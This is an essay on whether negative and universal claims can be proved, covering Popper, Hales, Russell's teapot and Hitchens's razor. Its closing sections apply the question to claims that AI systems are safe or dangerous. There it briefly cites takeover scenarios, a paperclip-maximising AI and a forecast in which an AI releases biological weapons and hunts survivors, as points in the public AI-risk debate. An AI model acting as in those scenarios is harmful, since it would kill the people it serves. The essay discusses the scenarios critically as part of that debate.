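# Proving a negative and whether AI safety claims are unprovable universal statements

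## What it means to say a negative cannot be proved

In everyday use, a negative claim is a claim that something does not exist or never happens, such as "there are no unicorns," "this drug has no side effects," or "nobody was in the house last night." According to a familiar saying, such claims can't be proved. People often pair the saying with a rule of debate that whoever asserts that something exists has to supply the evidence, and in most arguments the two are compatible. Together they imply that a believer in the Loch Ness monster should provide evidence for it, because nobody can prove that it doesn't exist.

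The saying that a negative cannot be proved is false as people usually put it, and relying on it can lead to opposite conclusions about artificial intelligence (AI). "This system is safe" sounds like a negative, a claim that using the system will never cause harm, while "this system is dangerous" sounds like an assertion that something exists. Someone who accepted both the saying and the rule that whoever asserts something must prove it would conclude that a developer can never prove safety and need not try, while the critic has to do all the proving. Someone who accepted only the saying might conclude that nobody should build the system at all, because its safety cannot be proved.

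Many careful people still accept the saying that a negative cannot be proved. The philosopher Steven Hales argued against it in a short essay, *You Can Prove a Negative* (2005), and added two examples when *Skeptic* magazine's newsletter ran a version in late 2007. In that version, Hales recalls that Michael Shermer, the magazine's publisher, conceded the point on television when the comedian Stephen Colbert pressed him about weapons of mass destruction, and that Colbert replied that people could then believe in anything. Richard Dawkins, in *The God Delusion*, treated it as trivial that nobody can absolutely prove the non-existence of anything.

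In *The Negative Effect Fallacy*, Enos, Fowler and Havasy (2017) trace the saying's use in the US Supreme Court to *Elkins v. United States*. The Court was considering whether the exclusionary rule, which keeps illegally seized evidence out of trials, prevents illegal searches. It thought that data could not settle this because "it is never easy to prove a negative". The Court confused two meanings of "negative". A fall in the number of illegal searches is negative in the arithmetic sense, a change below zero, and researchers measure such changes all the time.

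### Universal and existential claims

Logicians instead sort claims into universal and existential, which clears up most of the trouble. A universal claim is about every member of a set, such as "all ravens are black". An existential claim is a claim that at least one thing of some kind exists, such as "there is a white raven". A single instance that proves an existential claim is called a witness, so one white raven is a witness for "there is a white raven".

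The negation of a universal claim is an existential claim, and vice versa. Someone who denies that all ravens are black is claiming that at least one raven is not black, while someone who denies that there are unicorns is making a claim about everything that exists, that none of it is a unicorn.

A logic text, the University of Texas at Austin's *Is It Really Impossible to Prove a Negative?*, works through a case in symbols. Write ∀x for "for every x", ∃x for "there is an x such that", ¬ for "not", → for "if ... then" and ∧ for "and". The negative claim that not all birds can fly is then

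¬∀x (Bird(x) → CanFly(x)).

If a statement fails to hold for every x, there must be some x for which it fails, so the "not" can move inside as long as ∀ changes to ∃:

∃x ¬(Bird(x) → CanFly(x)).

An "if ... then" statement of this kind fails in exactly one circumstance, when the first part is true and the second part is false. So the line above is equivalent to

∃x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬CanFly(x)),

which in English is "there is a bird that cannot fly". A baby emu proves it. The same trick handles the claim that not every even number has an even number right after it: take 2, and look at 3.

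"Not all birds can fly" is a negative, and one flightless bird, such as an emu, is enough to prove it. "All ravens are black" contains no negative word but is very hard to prove, because it is the same claim as "there is no raven of another colour". A claim can often be phrased with or without the word "no", but rephrasing it does not change whether it is universal or existential.

### Popper's asymmetry

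The classic account of why universal claims are hard to prove comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argues that no number of observed white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. Each observation covers one bird at one time and place, so even many observations don't establish the color of birds nobody has looked at. But one black swan refutes the universal claim by deduction. If all swans are white, then this one is white, and it isn't, so not all swans are white. Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens.

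This difficulty arises only for claims that Popper, in a later chapter, *Theories*, calls "strictly universal". His example from physics is that the energy of a harmonic oscillator (roughly, anything that vibrates like an ideal spring) never falls below a certain minimum. This claim covers any place and any time, so no finite list of claims about individual oscillators is equivalent to it. Popper contrasts it with the claim that no human being now living on Earth is taller than some height, say eight feet. That claim also has the form "for all", but he calls it "numerically universal" because the people now alive make up a finite set. Given enough time, somebody could measure every one of them, so the claim amounts to a long list of claims about individuals.

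Observation can verify a strict existential claim but never refute it, and can refute a strict universal claim but never verify it. Popper's reason is that "We cannot search the whole world", so nobody can confirm that something does not exist, has never existed and never will. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, where failing to see one in a particular place does not establish that nobody could see one somewhere else.

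Popper also pointed out that this applies to the most respected claims in science. The conservation of energy, for example, is equivalent to "there is no perpetual motion machine". If nobody could ever be justified in asserting a negative, nobody could be justified in asserting laws of physics like this one.

People who borrow Popper's argument tend to drop a caution he attached to it. Universal and existential claims are logically symmetrical, and the asymmetry arises only because people can observe only single things in single places. He also conceded that a counterexample settles the dispute only if everyone accepts it as one. Someone determined to defend the claim that all swans are white can say, without contradiction, that a black bird is not really a swan, or add an assumption to explain it away. Popper's answer was a rule of method, that scientists agree not to protect their theories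 this way. The rule hardly matters for swans, but it matters more for a word like "harm", because honest people disagree about what counts.

Evidence can sometimes count against an existential claim too. Popper's example is hafnium, element 72. Simply claiming that it existed gave chemists little guidance, and attempts to find it failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Once a theory gives searchers a good idea of where a thing should be and what it should look like, failure to find it begins to count against the claim that it exists.

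### Hales's case for proving negatives

According to Hales, no professional logician believes that a negative cannot be proved. His first counterexample is the law of non-contradiction, that no statement is both true and false. This law is a negative, and logicians can derive it without any premises. One such example refutes the saying, because the saying is a universal claim about negatives.

He then adds that "you can't prove a negative" is itself a negative, so anyone who proved it would refute it. A statement can be true even if no one can prove it, so this argument alone doesn't show that the saying is false, but the earlier example does.

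Another argument uses double negation. Any statement P is logically equivalent to not-not-P, so if you can prove that you exist, one more step proves that you are not nonexistent, which is a negative claim. Every provable claim has a negative equivalent that can be proved the same way, so being negative in form can't be an obstacle to proof.

A defender of the saying will probably feel cheated by now. Surely the saying was about things like unicorns, not about grammar. Hales has an argument for that as well:

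1. If there had ever been unicorns, the fossils would show some trace of them.
2. The fossils show no such trace.
3. So there were never any unicorns.

The form is modus tollens again, and it is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be too. An obvious objection is that Hales merely asserts the premises. He replies that if every premise needed its own proof, nobody would ever finish proving anything, positive or negative, so some premises have to be accepted without proof.

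This is right, but it doesn't establish that these two premises are what justify the conclusion, and the first one is shaky. Fossils form rarely, and a small population of animals in the wrong kind of soil might leave none. The second premise is more interesting because it is itself a claim of non-existence. Hales can use it only because the fossils people have collected form a finite, catalogued set. The argument therefore replaces a set nobody can search (every animal that ever lived) with one that people have searched. The first premise justifies that replacement, so the conclusion is only as strong as that premise. Many serious arguments that something does not exist have this structure, and the premise most worth challenging is nearly always the one that connects the searchable set to the unsearchable one.

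Hales thinks the saying that you can't prove a negative persists because people have noticed a real limit and blamed it on the wrong thing. Suppose searchers have scoured the world for Bigfoot and found no credible evidence. A believer can always reply that Bigfoot is hiding in the next stand of trees. The argument against Bigfoot is inductive. It reasons from observed cases to unobserved ones, so it can make its conclusion probable at best. But the same is true of inductive arguments for positive conclusions, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow or that the kitchen tap will give water. Hales suspects that some people who cite the saying are disappointed that induction is fallible, and that others badly want to go on believing in things like alien abductions. He concludes that negatives are as provable as any other claim.

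Popper would have rejected this, because he denied that there is any such thing as induction. A principle that licensed induction would have to rest on experience, which would take a further inductive principle to justify, and so on without end. He thought that retreating from "true" to "probable" only restarts the regress. He said that a theory that survives severe tests has "proved its mettle", but he did not think this made it probable. The two men therefore disagree about how much a long run of white swans supports the claim that all swans are white. They agree that no number of observations can make a universal claim over an unlimited set certain, whether or not the claim is phrased with a "no".

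### Four claims and what settles them

You can prove the claim "there is no elephant in this room" by looking, because the set to search is everything in the room, which is small, and an elephant is hard to miss. The philosopher A. C. Grayling gives a similar example in Prospect's *Grayling's question* (2008), where he asks how you would prove that a piggy bank contains no pennies. Such a proof has to meet two conditions. The search must cover the whole set, and the method must be one that would find the thing if it were there. Looking around the same room would not prove that it is free of anthrax spores, because a spore is too small to see.

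*There is no largest prime number.* Nobody could check infinitely many numbers, but the proof takes only a few lines and goes back to Euclid. If there were a largest prime, p, we could multiply together all the primes from 2 to p, add 1, and call the result N. Dividing N by any of those primes would leave a remainder of 1, so none of them would divide N. But every whole number above 1 has at least one prime divisor, so N would have a prime divisor larger than p, which is a contradiction. (N itself need not be prime. If p = 13, N is 30,031, which is 59 × 509.) The proof doesn't require examining the primes one at a time, because it uses properties that hold for all of them. Gusfield (2024), in *Yes You Can Prove a Negative!*, the opening chapter of a book on impossibility theorems, calls the saying that you can't prove a negative simply untrue in mathematics. Many of the theorems he has in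 mind are negatives about infinite sets.

The claim *there is no black swan anywhere* is false, and the black swans found in Australia were the witnesses that disproved it. Before then, people had seen many white swans but could not prove the claim. They had no way to search every lake, and they had no theory of swans that ruled out black feathers, so they could not reason about the whole set as Euclid did with primes. Inferring from the white swans that no black ones existed was reasonable on the evidence, but it was wrong.

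*There is no teapot in orbit around the Sun.* Bertrand Russell used this example to make a point about the burden of proof, but as a question of fact it falls between the other examples. If the claim concerns the solar system today, it covers a finite region, so it is numerically universal, like Popper's eight-foot claim. That doesn't help in practice, because no telescope could pick out a teapot at that distance. The University of Texas text discusses a similar claim, that there is no life except on Earth, and gives two ways to prove it: examine the entire universe with foolproof techniques, or reason from a sufficiently exact model of it. Nobody has such a model for extraterrestrial life, but people have something like one for teapots. Teapots are made in potteries on Earth, they can only get from there into solar orbit by rocket, and the people who launch rockets keep track of what goes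 on board. That is a very good reason to believe there is no teapot up there, but not quite a proof in Euclid's sense, since an engineer could have smuggled one aboard.

All four claims contain the word "no", but establishing them takes very different methods. A negative can be proved if someone can search the whole set with a method that would find the thing, or if something known about the set rules the thing out for every member at once. Otherwise, the claim may still be true and well supported, but a counterexample can't be ruled out.

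### Two senses of "prove"

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the word "prove", which Grayling says has two senses. One is deduction in a formal system, which applies rules to premises to reach a conclusion already contained in them. Euclid's argument is a proof of this kind. Such proof is watertight, but Grayling finds it only in mathematics and logic. Everywhere else, proof means enough evidence of the right kind to make it "irrational, absurd, irresponsible or even lunatic" to reject the conclusion. Looking into the piggy bank provides this second kind of proof.

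*Russell, Wittgenstein and the problem of the rhinoceros* recounts how the young Ludwig Wittgenstein refused to admit to Bertrand Russell that it was certain there was no rhinoceros in the room. Russell looked under the desks, half in jest, but Wittgenstein was unmoved, and Russell concluded that his student thought nothing empirical was knowable. Wittgenstein apparently had a special thesis about assertion in mind, so he may not have been making the ordinary sceptical point. If he meant logical certainty, looking under the desks could not have provided it, and if Russell meant ordinary knowledge, he already had it before he looked.

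Whether it is true that "you can't prove a negative" depends on what "prove" means. If it means deduce with certainty, nobody can prove there is no Bigfoot, but nobody can prove there are giraffes either, because observation doesn't give that kind of certainty. If it means provide enough evidence, people prove negatives every day, such as that there is no elephant in the room or that someone wasn't at a party. The saying seems both true and important only when the speaker uses the strict sense for negative claims and the relaxed sense for positive ones.

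The related slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence goes wrong in the same way. Failing to find something doesn't make its absence certain, but it is often evidence of absence, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find the thing if it were there. Seeing no elephant in a room is overwhelming evidence that there isn't one, while seeing no spore is almost no evidence, because spores are too small to see. Grayling mentions the limiting case, Carl Sagan's story of a man who claims to have an invisible, incorporeal and undetectable dragon in his garage. No search could count against that dragon, but this is a fault in the man's claim, since by his own account the dragon's presence makes no difference to anything.

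### The strongest form of "this system is safe"

Journalists and regulators met this problem with other technologies long before chatbots. In *You can show something is definitely dangerous, but not definitely safe*, Standage (2011) complains that he has lost count of the times people have demanded that some technology be "proven to do no harm". He considers this as impossible as proving there are no black swans, because however many ways one looks for harm, finding none does not mean that there is none. His title applies Popper's asymmetry to technology, and he is right that failing to find harm cannot make safety certain. But he is too quick to treat every safety claim like the claim about swans. Some may be closer to claims about what is in a piggy bank, which can be checked by looking inside, or claims about primes, which can be proved mathematically.

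Which of these a safety claim resembles depends on how much it covers. In its strongest form, "this system is safe" means that for every input and every situation, no harm follows. In symbols, with i for an input, s for a situation and Harm(i, s) for "giving the system i in s leads to harm":

∀i ∀s ¬Harm(i, s).

The inputs are the more manageable part. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, from a fixed vocabulary and up to some maximum length, so the set of possible inputs is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different inputs exactly 1,000 tokens long, while the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe is around 10^80. A claim about all of a model's possible inputs is therefore "numerically universal" in Popper's sense, but in practice it can no more be verified by checking every case than a strictly universal claim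 can.

The situations don't have even that much structure. They include who is using the system, what other software it can operate, what people do with its answers, and everything that may happen later on. Nobody can list them all, so nobody can check them one by one. A proof of the strongest claim would have to rely, as with the primes, on some fact that covers every case together. People dispute whether such a fact is available for an AI system. Some who doubt it appeal to undecidability, the result that for certain kinds of question no general procedure can always give the right answer.

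The denial of the strongest claim is existential: some input, in some situation, leads to harm. In symbols,

∃i ∃s Harm(i, s),

and a single documented case is a witness for it, provided that people agree that what happened was harm and that the system led to it.

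## The view that whoever asserts that something exists must show it

One example is enough to prove that something exists, but a search for something that doesn't exist may never end. Many people conclude from this difference that, in an argument, whoever asserts that something exists has the burden of proof, meaning they must support the claim or lose the point. Until they support it, everyone else can carry on as before.

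The best-known illustration of the rule is Bertrand Russell's teapot, and its best-known slogan is Hitchens's razor. Both come from arguments about God, so philosophers of religion have examined them most closely.

### Russell's teapot

In January 1952 the London magazine *Illustrated* published an interview with Russell. Later that month an assistant editor, Stanley Jackson, offered him a hundred guineas for an article of about 3,000 words, titled something like "Is there a God?", to open a series on religion. Russell dictated the article in early March, and Jackson thanked him for "a most stimulating piece of writing". The magazine never published it, and the editors of Russell's collected papers, who first printed it in 1997, call the reason a mystery.

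Near the end of *Is There a God?*, Russell (1952) complains that many orthodox people expect sceptics to disprove dogmas, when dogmatists ought to prove them. He imagines claiming that a china teapot orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, provided he was "careful to add that the teapot is too small to be revealed" by the best telescopes. Without that proviso, somebody might one day refute him by looking. There is nothing wrong with his reasoning so far, since he has only made a claim that nobody can check. But he would be talking nonsense if he went on to say that, because nobody can disprove the teapot, it is "intolerable presumption" to doubt it.

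Russell then supposes that ancient books affirmed the teapot's existence, that people heard it taught as sacred truth every Sunday, and that schools instilled it in children. Anyone who hesitated to believe in it would seem eccentric and would have to deal with a psychiatrist, or in an earlier age with the Inquisitor. Yet nobody would know any more about the teapot than before. Russell is attacking the assumption that there must be something reasonable in a belief that many people share. A believer could fairly reply that old books are sometimes evidence, because their writers may have seen what they describe, but no ancient writer could have seen the teapot.

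### Failure to disprove and low probability

The passage contains one argument, and a letter that Russell wrote in 1958 contains another that people often run together with it.

Russell argues in the essay that failure to disprove a claim is no reason to believe it. If it were, we would have equal reason to believe that the only piece of crockery between the Earth and Mars is a blue teapot and that it is a white jug, since nobody can disprove either claim, but they can't both be true. The argument doesn't depend on any view about how likely teapots are. It also establishes rather little, since it shows only that a believer can't support his claim by pointing out that nobody has refuted it. Russell seems to have known this. He says he will not assert dogmatically that the universe has no purpose, only that there is "no shred of evidence" for one, and he concedes that he cannot prove false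 the idea of a limited God who is doing his best.

The letter appeared in the collection *Dear Bertrand Russell* in 1969, so readers met this teapot well before the one in the essay. According to the text in *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, Russell wrote that nobody can prove there is no such teapot, "but nobody thinks this sufficiently likely to be taken into account in practice", and that he thought the Christian God just as unlikely. He said that strictly he ought to call himself an agnostic, but for practical purposes he was an atheist. If this argument from probability works, it justifies living as though there were no teapot, which the essay's argument can't do. But it needs a reason to think the teapot improbable, and that reason can't be that astronomers haven't seen it.

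A little arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that a thing is there before anyone looks, and d the probability that a search would find it if it were there. A search can come up empty in two ways. The thing is there and the searchers miss it, which has probability p(1 − d), or it isn't there, which has probability 1 − p. These add up to 1 − pd, so after an empty search the probability that the thing is there is

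p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

If p is one half and the search would succeed nine times in ten, the probability falls to 1 in 11. If d is zero, the probability stays at p and the search provides no evidence. Russell's proviso that the teapot is too small for telescopes to reveal sets d to zero. People are surely right to reject the teapot, so they must have had good reason to think it unlikely before any astronomer looked, and most criticism of the teapot starts from this point.

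### Hitchens's razor

Philosophers call a rule for eliminating ideas a "razor". Hitchens' razor is named after the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who wrote in a passage about miracles in *God Is Not Great* (2007), "What can be asserted without evidence can also be dismissed without evidence." An older Latin proverb, *quod gratis asseritur, gratis negatur* ("what is freely asserted is freely denied"), has much the same meaning. The phrase "Hitchens' razor" appeared on an online forum in October 2007 and on an atheist blog in December 2010, and the biologist Jerry Coyne helped popularise it after Hitchens died in December 2011.

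"Dismissed" could mean that you decline to argue, as when somebody tells you about the teapot, offers no grounds, and you change the subject. The razor justifies this, because nobody has time to refute everything that other people make up. "Dismissed" could also mean that you conclude the claim is false, which is closer to the Latin "denied". The razor doesn't justify that. A European in 1600 who announced on a whim that there were black swans would have had no evidence, and would have been right. People who had no more evidence than he did could reasonably have ignored him, but his lack of evidence didn't show that he was wrong.

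Who has the burden of proof in an argument is largely separate from what it is reasonable to believe afterwards. The philosopher Michael Antony illustrates this in *Where's The Evidence?* Suppose someone says that there are no electrons, and everyone agrees that he has the burden of proof. If he fails to support his claim, nobody else gains a right to believe in electrons without evidence. Belief in electrons needs its own support, and physics supplies plenty.

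Coyne uses both kinds of dismissal in *You can't prove a negative* (2013), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. Against a God who answers prayers and wants people to know him, he points to the absence of evidence we should expect, such as an effect in tests of intercessory prayer. In the formula's terms, d is well above zero, so finding no such evidence counts against this God, though a theologian would dispute whether d is as high as Coyne thinks. He grants that nobody can disprove a God who does nothing in the world but, following Hitchens, says that nobody need take such a God seriously. Only the first dismissal gives a reason to think that the God in question does not exist.

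Hitchens's sentence also doesn't mention existence. "There is no God" is an assertion, so the razor applies to it too. This is Antony's main complaint against the New Atheists, who demand evidence for belief in God but excuse themselves from giving any for their own view. William Lane Craig, a Christian philosopher, makes a similar point in *Excursus on Natural Theology (Part 26)* on his website, Reasonable Faith. He says that atheists who plead that nobody can prove a universal negative have in effect admitted that their own belief has no support. He rejects the plea himself, since he thinks one can prove that there are no married bachelors. If one person uses the razor against "there is a God" and another uses it against "there is no God", each can dismiss the other's claim. The razor favours the person who denies God's existence only if one adds the principle that only positive claims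 about existence carry the burden of proof.

### The case for the principle

The best argument for this principle is that it is usually easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't. Someone who says there is a white raven can produce the raven, or at least say where she saw it. Someone who says there isn't one would have to check every raven in the world. The person who says it exists also usually has a head start, because something must have given her the idea. It therefore seems sensible to ask for proof from the person who can provide it.

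Another reason to put the burden on whoever asserts existence is that it is easy to invent existence claims that nobody can refute. In 1913 the historian J. B. Bury gave the example of a race of English-speaking donkeys on a planet of Sirius who spend their time discussing eugenics. If every such claim deserved a hearing until somebody disproved it, the people with the most vivid imaginations would decide how everybody else spent their time. Many of these claims also contradict one another. If n claims exclude each other and the evidence favours none of them, each has a probability of at most 1/n, so when n is large each is improbable. This is probably the best way to get from "you have given me no evidence" to "I think you are wrong", but it works only for claims that are equally supported and can't be true together, unlike the claims that a teapot and a saucer are orbiting the sun.

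The argument that whoever asserts existence can show it with less work also has limits. Nobody could ever produce an instance of some existence claims, even if they are true. Antony's examples are that Aristotle sneezed on his twentieth birthday, which may well be true, and that there is a sombrero somewhere in the Sombrero Galaxy. In other cases the person who denies the claim can settle the matter more easily. Suppose a tenant says there are rats in the cellar, and the landlord, who has the only key, says there are none. The tenant is making the existence claim, but the landlord can go down and look. If the point of the rule is to give the work to the person who can do it easily, the landlord should do it. So the argument supports putting the burden on whoever is better placed to find out, who is usually but not always the person who affirms.

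### What the denier is committed to

The philosopher of religion Brian Garvey (2010), in *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, objects that the teapot is a bad analogy for the dispute over God's existence. People who disagree about the teapot can agree about every other feature of the world, but theists and atheists can't, because theists offer God as the explanation of why there is a universe and why it is as it is. Anyone who denies that God exists must therefore say that something else explains the universe or that nothing does. That is a substantial claim, and it seems fair to ask for some support for it.

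The obvious reply is that you can reject an explanation without having a better one. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicted, and Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, Vulcan, was pulling on it. *You look but do not find* (Brown and Key, 2019) uses Vulcan as a case where looking and not finding is good evidence of absence. Astronomers who gave up on Vulcan were committed to there being some other explanation of Mercury's orbit. They had none that worked until Einstein supplied one in 1915, but it wasn't unreasonable to doubt the planet before then.

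The same story helps Garvey, though. Le Verrier had made this kind of argument before, when he inferred from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that there must be another planet beyond it. Astronomers looked where he said and found Neptune. Even before anyone had seen Neptune, there was more reason to believe in it than in a teapot, because it explained those irregularities. When somebody posits a thing to explain certain facts, those facts are at least a little evidence for it, and a person who denies that it exists has to explain them some other way or leave them unexplained.

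In a book-length debate, Kenneth Pearce and Graham Oppy dispute how much of a gap there is in the case of God. Pearce says that God is unlike Russell's teapot because God answers the question of why there is something rather than nothing. Oppy holds that there are only natural things with natural causal properties. A defender of the positive-claim principle will favor Oppy's side, since both men believe in natural things and only Pearce adds anything to them. This is an appeal to Ockham's razor, the advice not to multiply entities beyond necessity. But as Antony points out, the advice applies only if the shorter list of entities can explain everything that needs explaining, and theists and atheists disagree about whether it can.

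Garvey's objection applies only to people who say there is no God, because those who merely decline to believe in God make no claim about why the universe exists. The people who say there is no God are also the ones who hoped to support their position with the teapot analogy.

### Background knowledge about teapots

Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher and a Christian, argues that having no reason to believe a claim doesn't show that it is false. Bishop summarises his counterexample in *The Right to Believe*, a review of the book that contains van Inwagen's chapter on the teapot. I have no sufficient reason to believe that a fair coin will land heads, but it would be silly to conclude that it won't. I should give heads a probability of one half. Our confidence that the teapot doesn't exist must therefore come from something other than missing evidence, and van Inwagen thinks it comes from background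 knowledge that makes the teapot extremely improbable to begin with. He thinks that at least some people have no comparable grounds for denying that God exists.

Alvin Plantinga used a similar example in *Is Atheism Irrational?*, the philosopher Gary Gutting's 2014 interview with him for the *New York Times*. Plantinga argued that nobody has good evidence that the number of stars is even, yet nobody concludes that it is odd, and the sensible attitude is to have no opinion. *Plantinga Interview* (Hall, 2014) quotes the passage with approval. Plantinga also argued that we do have evidence against the teapot, because only a rocket could have put it there, no country with such rockets is frivolous enough to spend the money, and we would have heard about it on the news.

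The coin and the stars are special cases, however. One half is the right answer for both because heads and tails divide the possibilities evenly, and so do even and odd. It can't be the general rule for claims that lack evidence, although some people treat it as one. Catholic Answers' *The Cosmic Teapot*, for example, maintains that if we really have no evidence either way, a thing is as likely to exist as not. Suppose we have no evidence about whether a distant galaxy contains a teapot, or about whether it contains a blue one. If each claim gets a probability of one half, then, since every blue teapot is a teapot, no probability is left for a galaxy with teapots but no blue ones. We would have become certain, from complete ignorance, that if the galaxy has any teapots, at least one is blue. The examples show that missing evidence leaves a person with whatever probability she started from,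 but not that she started from one half.

Russell does not seem to have made the mistake that van Inwagen describes. His essay stops at "no reason to believe", and his letter starts from improbability. The letter is weak where it calls God "just as unlikely" as the teapot, because Russell gives no argument there for thinking the two equally unlikely, and van Inwagen's criticism is a serious problem for him on this point. The philosopher Norwood Hanson did make the mistake in 1967, so a reader who commented at exapologist (2012), a blog on the philosophy of religion, went too far in thinking that nobody has ever argued that way.

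A defender of Russell can still question van Inwagen's starting point. Another reader at exapologist observed that philosophers have long argued over whether the concept of God makes sense, while nobody doubts that the concept of a teapot does. The reader added that if people had spent centuries devising arguments for the teapot, we might no longer find it absurd. A further comment was that hearing an idea often makes it seem more likely, whether or not it is true. Russell's remark about ancient books already contained this worry, which has some force against anyone who says, without further argument, that God doesn't strike him as improbable.

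Others have tried to work out the starting probability that God exists. The philosopher Michael Tooley argues that a perfectly good being is only one of several possible all-powerful beings, which differ in moral character, so someone who had to bet before seeing any evidence should bet against it. *A Default Argument for Atheism* (2009), a blog post, adds that if goodness comes in infinitely many degrees and God must have exactly the highest, the starting probability is zero or infinitely small, and if it is zero, no evidence could ever raise it. But the same reasoning would apply to Newton's law that gravity weakens with the square of the distance. The exponent could have had infinitely many values other than 2, so the law would have started at zero and no measurement could ever have supported it. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities, and nobody has found a division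 that everyone has to accept.

This hardly matters for ordinary things like teapots, because people share so much knowledge about them that they agree on the starting probability without noticing that they are using it. Plantinga's evidence about rockets supports Russell's treatment of the teapot, because it shows that people can have excellent reasons for rejecting something they have never looked for. But those reasons are about teapots, so they don't carry over to other things that nobody has disproved.

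### The razor and the principle under their own tests

If there is no evidence for Hitchens's razor, then by its own terms anyone may dismiss it. The defender's best answer is that the razor is advice about how to conduct arguments, much like Popper's rule that scientists should not protect their theories from refutation. Advice can be good or bad but not true or false, and the support for this advice is the argument already given about donkeys and limited time. This answer works if dismissing a claim means declining to argue about it. If it means concluding that the claim is false, then the razor amounts to a factual generalisation that claims made without evidence are false, and the black swans are a counterexample.

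The razor also needs an exception for beliefs that everyone holds without evidence. Van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything*, mentions philosophers who argue that anyone who strictly demanded evidence for everything would soon be asking what evidence there is that our senses are reliable, or that the future will resemble the past. Nobody has a good answer, but everyone keeps these beliefs. So the defender has to limit the razor to claims open to serious dispute. That limit is sensible, but it means that whether the razor applies to a claim depends partly on the audience.

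The positive-claim principle depends on how a claim is worded. Hales's double negation already showed that any claim can take a negative form, and Antony gives more natural examples. "Everything happens for a reason" is the same claim as "there are no coincidences", and "there is nothing supernatural" can become "reality is wholly natural". If the burden fell on whoever used the positive sentence, people could avoid it by rephrasing. In practice, the burden doesn't always fall on the positive claim either. Today it falls on someone who says "there are no atoms", not on someone who says there are.

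Antony's most elaborate case concerns Hanson's stronger thesis that having no good reason to think an existence claim true is itself good reason to think it false. There is no strong evidence that earthworms are conscious, so according to Hanson's thesis they aren't. But "earthworms are not conscious" can be restated as "the boundary between conscious and non-conscious creatures lies above the earthworm", which looks like a claim that a boundary exists in a certain place. There is no strong evidence for that claim either, so according to the thesis we should reject it too, and believe that earthworms both are and aren't conscious.

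Hanson can avoid the contradiction by restricting the thesis to claims that a witness could settle. The boundary claim isn't one of them. It says that there is a level such that no creature at or below it is conscious, and that earthworms are at or below that level. The first half contains a universal negative, so no single creature could be a witness for it, as a conscious earthworm would be for the opposite claim. The principle about the burden of proof can be restricted in the same way. Rewording a claim then doesn't change whether the principle applies, because it doesn't change whether a witness could settle the claim. But the restricted principle no longer covers many of the claims people argue about, which mix "there is" with "for all", and the rats in the cellar remain a problem for it. The restriction also doesn't solve Hanson's other problem. Many researchers believe that earthworms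 have some primitive consciousness, and it would be odd to call them irrational merely because nobody has strong evidence.

Some writers drop the distinction between positive and negative claims. Catholic Answers puts the burden on whoever is trying to convince somebody else, believer or atheist. Antony, following a paper by James Cargile, tentatively suggests that anyone who expects to be taken seriously should support what they say if asked. The historian Richard Carrier argues on his website that every claim has a prior probability and that the burden lies on whoever wants to overturn that probability. Carrier's proposal explains the teapot and the atoms equally well, which no rule about positive sentences can do. It helps less between a theist and an atheist, since each thinks the other should start from his view.

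These proposals concern argument, but sometimes a person has to act before the argument is over. Eva and Hartmann, two philosophers of science, try to explain everyday inferences such as that of a person who lets a fan run all night because he knows of no good reason to call it dangerous. They find such reasoning hard to fit into the standard theory of probability, which covers what to do with new evidence but has no agreed method for the lack of any. A nervous housemate could say that there is no good reason to think the fan is safe, and unplug it. The positive-claim principle favours leaving the fan on, because "one night this fan will start a fire" is the existential claim. But the principle takes no account of how old the wiring is, how hot the night will be, or how much worse a burnt house is than a stuffy bedroom, all of which most people would consider.

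## The view that those who call AI dangerous must show it

People who warn that something terrible might happen because of AI are often asked for evidence, and if they have little to offer, the discussion ends there. The person asking treats "AI is dangerous" as a claim that something exists, so whoever makes it has to support it, just as a believer in Russell's teapot would.

### The sceptics' challenge

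This view combines Standage's point that nobody can prove a technology harmless with the claim that critics must therefore prove it dangerous. Standage adds that when people have looked for harm in every way they can think of and found none, they can accurately say either that the technology is "safe as far as we can tell" or that nobody knows for certain that it is safe. A company will quote the first description and its critics the second. Standage doesn't say who should get their way in the meantime.

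The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put this more aggressively in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He says people who fear that AI will kill everyone argue that he can't rule out a catastrophe, so everybody must take precautions. He calls this unscientific and asks, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asks how anyone would know they were nearing a danger zone. He says the only answer he gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

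If the only answer to Marc Andreessen's questions about AI risk is that nobody can prove a catastrophe won't happen, he is right to reject it, because that is the argument Russell was mocking. But his question about what would falsify the hypothesis applies better to his own claim. By Popper's asymmetry, no observation could refute "some AI system will one day cause a catastrophe", while a single one could refute "no AI system ever will". So by Andreessen's own standard, the hypothesis that needs a test is that AI is safe. His essay opens by announcing that AI will not destroy the world, and he supports this by arguing that AI is a machine with no goals, which will no more come alive than a toaster will. But a chess program isn't alive either, and it still beats people who are trying to win. His question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone is much better, because it asks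 for something people could observe before a catastrophe.

The argument resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that AI is already doing harm and that machines will presumably be superintelligent one day. But he says nobody has explained how superintelligence plus a motive would lead to every human's death, and that he has "never, ever seen anyone from that world" treat the question "with nuance and sophistication". The best attempt he knows of is Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its explanation unconvincing when he reviewed it in 2025.

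Two weeks later the psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a public debate with the blogger Scott Alexander. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) wrote that "most of the doomer scenarios are preposterous". His first example was an AI so intent on making paperclips that it uses our bodies as raw material. In November, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* criticized *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of the forecast's endings, an AI releases biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors.

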